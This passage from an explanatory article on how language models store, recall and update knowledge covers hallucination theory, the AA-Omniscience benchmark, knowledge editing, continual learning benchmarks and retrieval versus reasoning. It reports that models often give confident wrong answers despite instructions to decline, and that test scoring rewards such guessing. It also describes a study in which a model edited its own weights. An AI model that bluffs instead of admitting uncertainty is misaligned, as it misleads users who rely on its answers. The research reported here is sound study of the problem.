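Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four. The stricter test is closer to what people mean by knowing something, but under it a model that always names the bassist and never the band counts as failing to recall the fact. In the larger models, 40% to 50% of the failures were on the reverse questions alone. GPT-5 can therefore still produce some of the quarter of facts it holds but fails to recall, just not reliably for every form of the question.

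The comparison between popular and obscure subjects is harder to explain away, since both had to meet the same standard. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth, a difference of 5 points. Among the facts it encoded, the difference in recall was 21 points. The following table gives the share of encoded facts that two of the models recalled:

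| Model | Facts or questions | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Most visited pages | 85% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Least visited pages | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | Direct questions | 83% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | Reverse questions | 74% | 93% |

The researchers ran 104 statistical tests comparing questions that reused Wikipedia's phrases with more conversational ones, and none showed a significant effect of wording. This need not conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li's result, because people have probably restated most Wikipedia facts many times elsewhere, which gives models the varied wording that a single biography lacked.

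Calderon and colleagues also gave the models the reverse questions in multiple-choice form, and the disadvantage mostly vanished. Nine of the 13 models did better on these than on direct multiple-choice questions. The researchers conclude that models learn the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one. However, a list of options that includes Oasis gives the model the band's name. The model can then recall where Oasis first played and match that to the question, using only the forward link. The multiple-choice result therefore shows that the fact is in the weights, which nobody disputes for these facts, but not that the weights hold a link from the club to the band.

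### Why writing more helps a model remember

Writing out their reasoning let models trained to do so recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. This is surprising because recalling a fact such as the name of a band's bassist doesn't require step-by-step deduction.

Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations. Written reasoning might make the answers more varied, so that one of eight is more likely to be right by luck. It might let the model deduce the answer from other facts, for example by going from Oasis to Manchester and then to a club known for new bands. Or it might help the model recall the stored fact itself, because writing related details creates a context more like the one in which it learned the fact.

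More varied answers would make a model more likely to be right at least once without making it consistently right. The models trained to reason became more consistent, which rules out luck as the main cause. Gemma 3, a family of small open models, did not have that training. When prompted to reason, its three larger versions became more likely to be right at least once, but less likely to be right almost every time.

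Deduction is harder to rule out. Written reasoning recovered at most 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded, a far smaller share than for encoded facts. This is consistent with recall, but a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to deduce it. The researchers favor recall because the facts are simple. Recall does seem more likely, though their experiment does not settle the question.

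In either case, models need some of the mechanisms of reasoning to recall stored facts. The strongest models could recall 10% to 20% of the facts only by writing out their reasoning, which also adds time and expense to every question. To use written reasoning sparingly, a model would have to detect when a direct answer is likely to fail.

### Why rare facts are still missing

The best models encode nearly all the Wikipedia facts tested, yet a model's size still limits how many rare facts it can produce. Both can be true because even a little-visited Wikipedia article is prominent compared with most of what people have written down. The researchers chose Wikipedia partly because developers are likely to give it priority in training data. Encyclopedia facts also tend to appear in many other places.

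In their experiment too, size limited how many facts the models encoded, until the models were large enough. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with about a billion weights, failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion. As encoding improved, recall failures made up a growing share of the errors. This was partly inevitable, because an error counts as a recall failure only if the model has encoded the fact.

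Testing a model with written reasoning is one way to tell whether it lacks a fact about an obscure subject or just fails to recall it. Such reasoning helps models produce many facts they have encoded but few they haven't. It brought no gain on the most obscure tier of Li's Incompressible Knowledge Probes, so those facts are probably absent from the weights, not just hard to recall. The main problem is therefore now recall for well-documented subjects and still storage for obscure ones. Developers can improve recall with better training and more reasoning, but missing facts call for larger models, different training data or outside sources.

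### Why models guess

A model that cannot produce a fact often gives a false answer instead of saying that it can't. In Calderon and colleagues' experiment, fewer than 5% of responses were neither plainly right nor plainly wrong, though the instructions asked for short answers only.

Recall fails partly because of pretraining. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that a model that predicts text well must produce falsehoods about arbitrary facts at a certain rate, regardless of its architecture or how clean its data is. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) generalized the proof by comparing writing true statements with sorting statements into true and false. Writing is at least as hard, because a model that never wrote falsehoods would have to give every false statement a very low probability, and anyone could use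 those probabilities to sort true statements from false ones. If nothing in the training data allows such sorting, the model must sometimes write falsehoods.

Their basic result, for a model that writes statements without a prompt, is

err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V| / |E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's statements that are false. The sorting error, err_sort, is the error rate when someone uses the model's probabilities to separate true from false statements in an even mix of the two. |V| is the number of possible true statements, and |E| is the number of possible false ones. The miscalibration term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from actual frequencies. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

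Suppose all the statements give birthdays of people who never appear in the training data. Each person has one true date and 364 false ones. Sorting can do no better than a coin toss, so err_sort is 1/2. If δ is zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is roughly how often a random date is wrong.

In a collection of text, some birthdays appear many times, some once and some never. The proportion that appear exactly once can be used to estimate how many are missing, by a method the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Kalai gave his own birthday as an example. It is in the autumn, but when he asked DeepSeek-V3 for the date three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1.

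The bound applies to a model that imitates the text it trained on. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would be useless at predicting text. The bound also doesn't explain every hallucination. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that tend to appear more than once, such as references to books and articles. The invented references that Smith and colleagues counted must have other causes, such as a network too small to keep the details apart. A model can also err even when it has all the information it needs. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials.

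Post-training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with a 25% chance of being right therefore scores a quarter of a point on average if it guesses and nothing if it declines. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in an exam, except that models are always being tested. A model that honestly reports its uncertainty will score below an otherwise identical model that always guesses, so developers who compete on such tests have a reason to prefer the one that guesses.

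With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, the same guess loses half a point on average, and guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. With a three-point penalty, the chance must be above 75%. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few tests for hallucination will not be enough while the best-known tests still reward guessing, so they want the scoring of those tests to change.

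### Whether guessing can be fixed

AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a test with such a penalty, made by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It covers 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, while 25 counts as partly correct and 28.0 as wrong. Models get no search engine or documents and are instructed to answer only if they are confident.

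If a model gives c correct, p partly correct and i incorrect answers, and declines a questions, then

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

The net score runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the proportion of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all.

When the test launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the most correct answers, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%, respectively. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released that month, had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

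Artificial Analysis launched a harder version of its AA-Omniscience benchmark in October 2026. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published, then added new ones, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, at 68%.

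These figures are enough to work out how often Fable 5.1 guesses. It answered 68 of every 100 questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it answered 68 − 46 = 22 incorrectly. That is about 69% of the 32 questions it missed, although the instructions told it to decline when unsure. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a similar rate, 72.6%, for the same model on the earlier version.

Two of Google's models behave very differently. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest of all, at 4%. The approximate figures in this table follow from the published ones:

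| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most about 48% | 2% to 3% | 4% | at most 46 |

Google's figure fell from 88% to 4% in about a year, and the change in questions can hardly account for that. A capable model can therefore learn to decline most of the questions it would get wrong. Kalai and colleagues' proof does not rule this out, because it covers models fresh from pretraining. They also cite earlier findings that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answer is correct, and training could use that information. Memorized answers to the published questions probably do not explain the results, since Artificial Analysis found that net scores on public and private questions differed by only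 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

A model with little knowledge can still have a low hallucination rate. On the earlier version, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero, enough to rank fourth out of 36 at the launch. Argon answers at most about 48% of the questions correctly, at least 20 points below Fable 5.1. It may hold fewer of these facts, or it may decline some questions that it would have answered correctly, and the published scores are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

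The right amount of guessing is therefore partly a matter of choice. From Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, correct answers on the earlier version of the test rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per hundred questions, the newer model gave about 1.8 more correct answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the net score stayed the same. A user who can easily check an answer may prefer the newer model, but for a doctor or a lawyer, an extra wrong answer may do far more harm than an extra correct one does good.

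Not every developer has moved in Google's direction. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it answered 7 points more questions correctly than Opus 4.8. It also found that the hallucination rate had risen by 14 points, to 50%, because the model answered more often when uncertain. Ordinary accuracy tests would have shown only the improvement. Artificial Analysis now includes the hallucination rate in its overall model ranking, much as Kalai and colleagues proposed, but gives it half the weight of accuracy on the same test.

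## How a trained model takes in new knowledge

A model that finished training in June has nothing in its weights about the result of an election in July. Developers normally freeze the weights before releasing a model, so what users tell it afterward doesn't change them. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories and is aware of the present but cannot form new memories that last. The model similarly has only what pretraining left in its weights and whatever fits in its context window.

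Developers freeze a trained model's weights partly as a safeguard. Many people use the same copy of the weights, so a change made for one user would affect everyone else, and the developer would have to test the model again.

People can give a trained model new knowledge in four main ways. They can place text in its context window, connect it to a search engine or a memory file, edit the weights that produce a particular fact, or train it further.

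### Text in the context window

Suppose a village elects a new mayor, Anna Weber. The simplest way to give a model this fact is to paste the newspaper report into the conversation. The model can answer questions about Weber at once, and its other knowledge stays intact. It can also use the fact in either direction, so it avoids the reversal curse.

But the knowledge lasts only as long as the conversation. In the next one, somebody has to supply the report again and the model has to reprocess it. In a standard transformer, every new token also attends to all the earlier ones, so answers take more computation as the context grows. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) argues that this approach fails for tasks that build up context over days or weeks.

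### Search and external memory

A search system keeps documents outside the model and adds only the relevant ones to the context. In the usual design, called retrieval-augmented generation, software splits the documents into passages and turns each passage into a vector, so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. It also turns the user's question into a vector, then adds the passages with the closest vectors to the context. To record the new mayor, somebody only has to add a document. The store can hold far more than a context window, and users can check an answer against its source.

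An agent can also write its own store of knowledge. *CLIN* (2023), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes an early agent that kept a memory of its attempts at tasks such as growing a plant in a simulated world. Its weights never changed, but the memory raised its score on new tasks by 13 points before it had practiced them. Updating the memory during practice added another 7 points.

If the search returns the wrong passages, the model answers as if the newspaper report did not exist. The model may also not search at all, because it readily recalls the old mayor and nothing obvious prompts it to look for a new one.

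Stored notes can make an agent perform worse. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had agents save useful instructions as they repaired code, and found that an instruction from one family of tasks could hurt performance on another. Over 27 randomized runs, retrieving only the instructions for the current family raised average performance by 0.063 compared with one shared memory and by 0.055 compared with never updating the memory, so the shared memory was slightly worse than one that was never updated.

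### Editing a single fact

Editing is meant to change one fact in the weights and leave the rest alone. The best-known method comes from Meng and Bau's team and treats a feed-forward step as a lookup table. The table's values form the columns of a matrix W. For a given subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, the strengths with which the keys match form a vector m, and the step adds Wm to the token's vector. The method searches for an output v that would make the model write "Rome" instead of "Paris". It then replaces W with

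W′ = W + (v − Wm)(C⁻¹m)ᵀ / (mᵀC⁻¹m).

The matrix C records which keys tend to match together in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by m gives exactly v, so the Eiffel Tower now leads to Rome. For another subject, with match strengths n, the output changes by (v − Wm) times (mᵀC⁻¹n) / (mᵀC⁻¹m). This fraction is close to zero if n has little in common with m, so the model should still place Big Ben in London.

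The same precision helps explain why editing a fact often fails to change what follows from it. A person who heard that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome would also revise which river visitors can see from the top and which metro station is nearest. A network may store those facts separately, so the edit does not change them. Written reasoning can recover some consequences, because a model that has written "Rome" can then recall that Rome is in Italy. But it may also recall that the tower overlooks the Seine, which conflicts with the new location.

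Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, give the example of an edit that moves the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania, which makes it unclear how a model should answer a question about who will win the European football championship. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on false facts that contradicted well-documented ones, it correctly answered only 17.86% of questions about related facts.

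That is a harsh test, because real news seldom contradicts so much text. In one popular set of false edits, 38% of the pairs, such as "UK" and "Europe", appear together in at least 1,000 Wikipedia articles. News of a new village mayor contradicts far less. Even so, Zheng and colleagues consider editing a poor way to make many updates.

### Further training and catastrophic forgetting

Further training on new text works like pretraining. It changes many of the weights that old knowledge depends on, but the loss is computed only on the new text, so it doesn't measure the damage to that knowledge. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when a network loses much of what it could do before. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after they taught a small network to add one to other numbers, then to add two, and found that it had lost the earlier sums.

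Zheng and colleagues found that training Llama 3.1 8B on just 100 false facts caused severe forgetting. The model's accuracy on questions about the same or similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, fell from 54% to 10%. When the researchers added examples of unchanged facts, the model kept an accuracy of 52% and learned the false facts just as well.

The standard way to limit forgetting is replay, which mixes old material into the new training data. Another is to limit which weights can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for example, freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. A developer can also pretrain again on the old and new text together, but this is far too expensive to repeat for every small update.

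### Teaching models fictional news from the 2030s

It is hard to test whether a model has learned a new fact if the fact may already be in its training data. Zheng and colleagues therefore invented news that no model could have seen. Their test, ParallelEvents, covers 41 fictional events and their aftermath between 2030 and 2035, including elections, disasters, sports tournaments and economic crises. In one, Typhoon Kael hits Japan with winds of 130 knots and causes floods in Okinawa. Language models drafted the events, and human reviewers checked them for contradictions and corrected about 35% of the people, places and other entities in them.

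The test has three kinds of questions. Some ask for one fact, such as the typhoon's wind speed. Others require linking several facts, about three on average. The third kind, causal questions, asks about consequences that the new facts do not state, such as how an event would affect the local economy.

The researchers also developed a training method called Synapse. A larger model, GPT-4.1, writes news articles about the events, and the smaller model learns to predict their text. GPT-4.1 then writes questions, each with a good answer and a bad one. The good answer includes worked reasoning, while the bad one is outdated, invented or an unnecessary "I don't know". For some questions with no known answer, the good response is to decline. Training raises the probability of the good answer relative to the bad one. Half of the question-and-answer data is general material unrelated to the events,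 to prevent forgetting.

Their main experiment added 542 facts to three small models and asked 1,314 questions. This table compares Synapse with the average of two methods that put the new facts in the prompt:

| Model | Facts in the prompt | Synapse |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 73.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 57.7% | 64.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53.7% | 79.1% |

Synapse scored about 14 points higher on average, and its largest advantage was on causal questions, where the prompt methods averaged 33%. Part of that advantage came from answering more often, since models with the facts in their prompts declined to answer 44% of the causal questions.

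On questions about a single fact, however, models with retrieved facts in their prompts beat Synapse, getting 91% right. About two-thirds of the questions on which the better prompt method outperformed Synapse had a number as the answer, such as a wind speed. When the researchers gave the Synapse models ten retrieved facts with each question, those models no longer trailed on single-fact questions and kept their lead on the harder ones. More elaborate systems that searched a network of linked facts were only 17% accurate, because they often failed to find the relevant facts and declined to answer.

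Training on the events alone caused some forgetting. Llama's score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 22.8% to 14.0%, and mixing in the general material brought it back to 24.8%. The mixing helped Olmo less. Its score on MMLU-Pro fell from 40.9% to 35.5% and recovered only to 37.4%.

Synapse also needs far more text than a person, who can learn that Anna Weber is the mayor from one sentence. Teaching the 542 facts took about 235,000 words of articles and 28,000 training questions, or roughly 430 words and 50 questions per fact. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models need to see a fact in varied forms to recall it reliably.

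### Consolidating memories during "sleep"

Behrouz and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, want a model to do this kind of studying by itself. Their method alternates between a waking phase, in which the model takes in new text, and a sleep phase, in which it moves what it has learned into more permanent weights.

The network has several feed-forward blocks, some updated often and others rarely. Before new learning overwrites a fast block, the method adds a small set of new weights to the next slower block. It trains only these weights, so that the network's outputs match those from before the fast block changed. The slower block's older weights stay frozen, so the new knowledge does not overwrite what they hold.

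In a second stage, called dreaming, the model writes practice text about the new material. Separate copies of the model train on different pieces of this text. If a copy then does better on a task, the method rewards the model for writing the piece that copy trained on, so the model gradually learns to write more useful text.

In one experiment, the model had to learn from encyclopedia passages and answer questions without seeing them again:

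| Method | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary training on the passages | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL, an earlier method using self-written text | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Full sleep method | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Ordinary training on the passages had almost no effect. Most of the improvement came from text the model wrote itself, and the full method was only 2 to 3 points better than SEAL. Even then, the model missed more than half of the questions about material it had just been trained on.

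The method did more to prevent forgetting. When models learned two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, those that relied on context alone lost most of what they had gained. A version with three stages of consolidation performed almost as well as it had after learning each language separately. The experiments used models of about 1 to 8 billion weights, so we don't yet know how well sleep works in the largest models. The method also uses up additional weights every time the model sleeps.

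### A model that edited its own weights

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) reports that a model changed its own weights without any training. The researchers gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model, its graded answers to practice math problems and a Python session where it could read and overwrite its weights. Their software blocked the calculations that ordinary training uses. The model could run itself up to 20 times per session to test its edits or inspect its internal vectors.

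In the most successful session, the model raised one setting by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. Much of this gain apparently came from finishing more answers. Before the edit, the model sometimes got stuck, and on one problem it repeated a sentence 549 times until it reached the length limit. The edit therefore made the model get stuck less often and did not add knowledge.

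The model also repaired a damaged copy of itself. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix with random noise, after which the copy solved none of the test problems. The model found the damaged matrix and limited its extreme values, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model.

In five of the eight sessions that used this procedure, the model withdrew its edits because they did not help enough. Every session started again from the original weights, so the experiment does not show that improvements can build on one another. Three smaller models in the same family failed. One made no edit, and the other two made edits that left them unable to solve any problems. The experiment does show that a fairly large model can diagnose some faults in its own weights. The researchers did not test the separate problem of learning something new, such as a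 new mayor's name or a new trade.

### Whether agents improve with experience

People learn much of what they know about their work gradually, rather than from a list of facts. A new analyst, for example, discovers over time which database tables are unreliable and what the abbreviations mean. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents learn this way.

The benchmark has six tasks, each a long series of related problems with a hidden structure that an agent can discover only by working on them. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The column that marks verified purchases is named "vrf", and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns,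 so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The other tasks involve software, radio signals, disease outbreaks, sales forecasts and poker.

A high score could simply mean that the underlying model is good at databases. To separate learning from ability, the researchers run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every problem. The normalized gain is

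gain = (r_exp − r_fresh) / (r_max − r_fresh),

where r_exp is the average score with experience, r_fresh is the average score without it, and r_max is the highest possible score. If a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%.

The best system had a gain of 25.4%. It was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history of its work in the context window and no special memory. The researchers conclude that this simple approach beats systems designed to manage memory. The following table shows ten of the twelve systems they tested:

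| Model | How it keeps its experience | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in context | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, which condenses long histories | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad that the model updates | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
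| GPT-5.4 | Codex, which condenses long histories | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which maintains a playbook | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad that the model updates | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad that the model updates | 9.4% | $13.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history in context | 6.2% | $15.20 |

The comparison within each model is less one-sided. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 and plain context had almost the same gain and cost. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did slightly better than plain context, but the difference is within the margin of error. The results do show that elaborate memory systems often cost more without producing a larger gain.

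The tasks may also favor plain context because they are short. The radio signals task has 90 problems and the others have at most a few dozen, while a year of a worker's experience would not fit in any context window. The researchers did not test any method that updates weights.

Many agents held on to early wrong conclusions despite feedback that their answers were incorrect. Even the best system improved very little on the software, disease and poker tasks. A more capable model did not necessarily learn more, since Claude Opus 4.7's gain of 19.5% was smaller than Sonnet 4.6's.

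These models date from April 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Later benchmarks examine more closely what makes memory useful. *AgentCL* (2026) uses two kinds of task series: some designed so that earlier solutions can be reused, and ordinary ones where they may not be. If nothing carries over from one task to the next, a test can't measure the benefit of a good memory. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models with several agent programs and memory systems and found that models differ widely in how they use the same memory. According to *ContinualSkillBench*, stronger models benefit more reliably than weaker ones from maintaining a collection of written skills.

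### Why GPT-5 scored 9 for knowledge and 0 for storage

Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as AGI if it has at least the range of mental abilities, and the skill in each, of a well-educated adult. They divide intelligence into ten abilities, following a theory that psychologists use to design intelligence tests, and give each ability up to 10 points. Their scorecard has separate entries for general knowledge, for retrieving stored knowledge and for storing new experiences:

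| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| All ten abilities | 27 | 57 |

The scorecard uses "storage" to mean acquiring and keeping new information. Typical tests ask the system to summarize the ending of a novel draft it read yesterday, or to format a balance sheet to a standard the user explained earlier in the week. People who say deep learning has solved storage usually mean what the scorecard calls general knowledge. GPT-5 knew a great deal but retained nothing new, so their claim can be true even though the model failed the storage tests. The total score more than doubled between the two models, while the storage score stayed at zero.

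The scores are dated, because the paper rated only these two models and several generations have followed. The retrieval scores, for instance, lost all 4 points for hallucination, but some newer models hallucinate much less. Agents with memory files could probably pass some of the storage tests, such as remembering a grocery list. That would not satisfy Hendrycks and colleagues, who call long contexts and search "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to hide a weakness.

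Some critics think the scorecard is too lenient about this weakness. A system could score 90 out of 100 while being unable to remember anything new, which the paper acknowledges is a kind of amnesia. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting all ten abilities equally, because a system can be intelligent without being fast but lacks something essential if it retains nothing. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores using several kinds of average, including the geometric mean, which falls to almost zero if any one score is zero.

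### Whether lasting learning is the main gap

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued that lasting learning matters in a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to use language models for jobs such as editing transcripts. They did reasonably well but didn't improve with feedback as an employee would. He thought people are valuable at work less for their raw intelligence than for building up context, learning from failures and picking up small improvements as they practice.

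Patel compares relying on a written memory to teaching the saxophone through notes. A student tries to play once, makes a mistake and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the notes become. If he is right, a written memory cannot replace learning that changes the system itself.

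Leading reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton reach a similar conclusion through a different argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that models have used up much of the best human-written data, and that imitating it cannot produce new discoveries. They propose that future agents learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years instead of short conversations. Rewards would come from measurable effects, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, and not only from a person's opinion of an answer. As evidence, they cite Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human-written proofs and then generated 100 million more by practicing with a program that checks proofs.

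AlphaProof is good evidence that systems can learn from experience, but weaker evidence that they must do so on the job. A developer can have a system practice this way before release, then freeze its weights. Most jobs also lack anything like a proof checker. A manager may take months to find out whether a decision was good, and even then cannot be sure what caused the result.

The opposing view is that longer contexts, better notes and frequent retraining may together be enough. A model already learns within a conversation, and a larger context window makes that learning last longer. Notes carry the most useful lessons into the next conversation. Developers release new models several times a year, and each can include recent events and lessons from earlier use. A model doesn't need to store a fact such as a mayor's name in its weights if it can look it up in a second. An AI system also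 has an advantage over an employee, since thousands of copies can share one set of notes.

This reply is convincing for facts. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, lookup was better than training for recalling exact details, and it takes far less work than writing hundreds of words for every fact. The reply is less convincing for skills and for understanding what a new fact implies. In the same experiment, models with every relevant fact available still did badly on causal questions until training changed their weights. Those models were small, though, and larger ones may be much better at inferring consequences from their context.

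Frequent retraining suits public knowledge that many users need, but a company's habits and unwritten rules are private, and a developer cannot easily train a shared model on them. Separate weights for each customer could solve this, but every version would need testing for forgetting and unsafe behavior. For a direct comparison, researchers could give the same frontier model the same job for several months, once with notes alone and once with regular updates to its weights. Continual Learning Bench could test both kinds of system, but its tasks are too short to show what happens after months of work.

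## How retrieval and reasoning are told apart

In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang and colleagues distinguish retrieval from reasoning by how much the information changes on the way to the answer. A system retrieves when it finds a relevant fact and passes it on with little or no change. It reasons when it derives something from the information it has, through steps such as inference, calculation, comparison or keeping track of a changing situation. "What is the capital of Australia?" is close to the retrieval end, while "Is Canberra closer to Sydney than Edinburgh is to London?" is closer to the reasoning end because it requires comparing two distances.

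### Three hard cases

Most adults memorized the answer to 7 × 8 at school, so by this definition they retrieve it, while a child who adds up seven eights reasons to it. The equation appears so often in a language model's training text that the model doesn't need to calculate the answer. The question alone therefore doesn't show which process produced the answer.

Hardly anyone has memorized the answer to 47 × 86. The usual way to work it out on paper is to recall four products from the times table (7 × 6, 4 × 6, 7 × 8 and 4 × 8), then shift and add them. Much of this calculation is retrieval in a fixed order. The reasoning is in choosing the order and using the intermediate results in later steps.

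A student can recite Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes without understanding it, recalling each inference rather than making it. Someone who understands the proof can adapt it, for instance to show that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Textbooks contain that variant too, so an examiner would need a rarer one to test understanding. A model's written reasoning calls for the same caution, because it may largely repeat a worked solution from its training text.

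A medical diagnosis can be at either end of the scale from retrieval to reasoning. A doctor may recognize a typical measles rash at a glance. If a patient has a fever, joint pain and conflicting test results, the doctor has to recall many diseases, compare each with the findings and work out which further test would distinguish them. The harder diagnosis needs both more reasoning and more knowledge, and a single scale cannot show both increases.

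Wang and colleagues in effect score models separately on knowledge and reasoning, using a different group of tests for each. Across the 16 open models they tested, knowledge scores rose more consistently with model size within a family than reasoning scores did. Telling the models to reason step by step raised the reasoning scores of 14 models but the knowledge scores of only nine, and the overall change in knowledge was not statistically significant. These results fit the definition, since extra steps should help most when the information has to change.

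### Changing the facts so that memory gives the wrong answer

Researchers can test whether a model has memorized an answer by changing the question slightly so that the answer becomes wrong. Wang and colleagues did this by replacing the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above." A model that works out the answer should notice that it is missing. On a set of science questions, accuracy fell sharply for all six models. Adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option made little difference. On mathematics questions, writing out their reasoning made some of the models more robust, but not all. The models apparently relied on recognizing the right option, although they may also have been reluctant to choose "none of the above."

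In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten fictitious versions of every article, with new people, places, dates and numbers. Hand-written rules kept each version consistent and plausible, so that casualties still added up to the stated total and people had realistic lifespans. The model could read the article while answering, and each question took the same steps to answer in every version, so only the familiarity of the content changed.

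All nine models did worse on the fictitious articles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of them, fell from 95.67% to 92.30%. That looks like a small drop, but it means 1.8 times as many errors. Some questions had the same answer in both versions, and others had no answer in the text. Among questions whose answers did change, the drop was larger, as this table shows for four of the models:

| Model | Accuracy, real articles | Accuracy, fictitious articles | Drop on reasoning questions whose answers changed | Drop on lookup questions whose answers changed |
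|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 7.8 points | 3.1 points |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 8.0 points | 7.8 points |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | 6.6 points | 5.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 6.6 points | 1.9 points |

Direct recall of real answers is not the main reason the models got reasoning questions about the fictitious article wrong. Tighidet and colleagues counted how often a wrong answer matched the real fact, which would suggest that the model had ignored the article and answered from memory. This happened in only 1.0% to 3.2% of failures on these questions, depending on the model.

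Part of the loss may come from reading text full of unfamiliar names rather than from reasoning, because all nine models also lost accuracy on lookup questions, whose answers are stated in the article. GPT-OSS 120B lost almost as much accuracy on lookup as on reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell considerably more on reasoning than on lookup, so unfamiliar text may not explain the whole loss.

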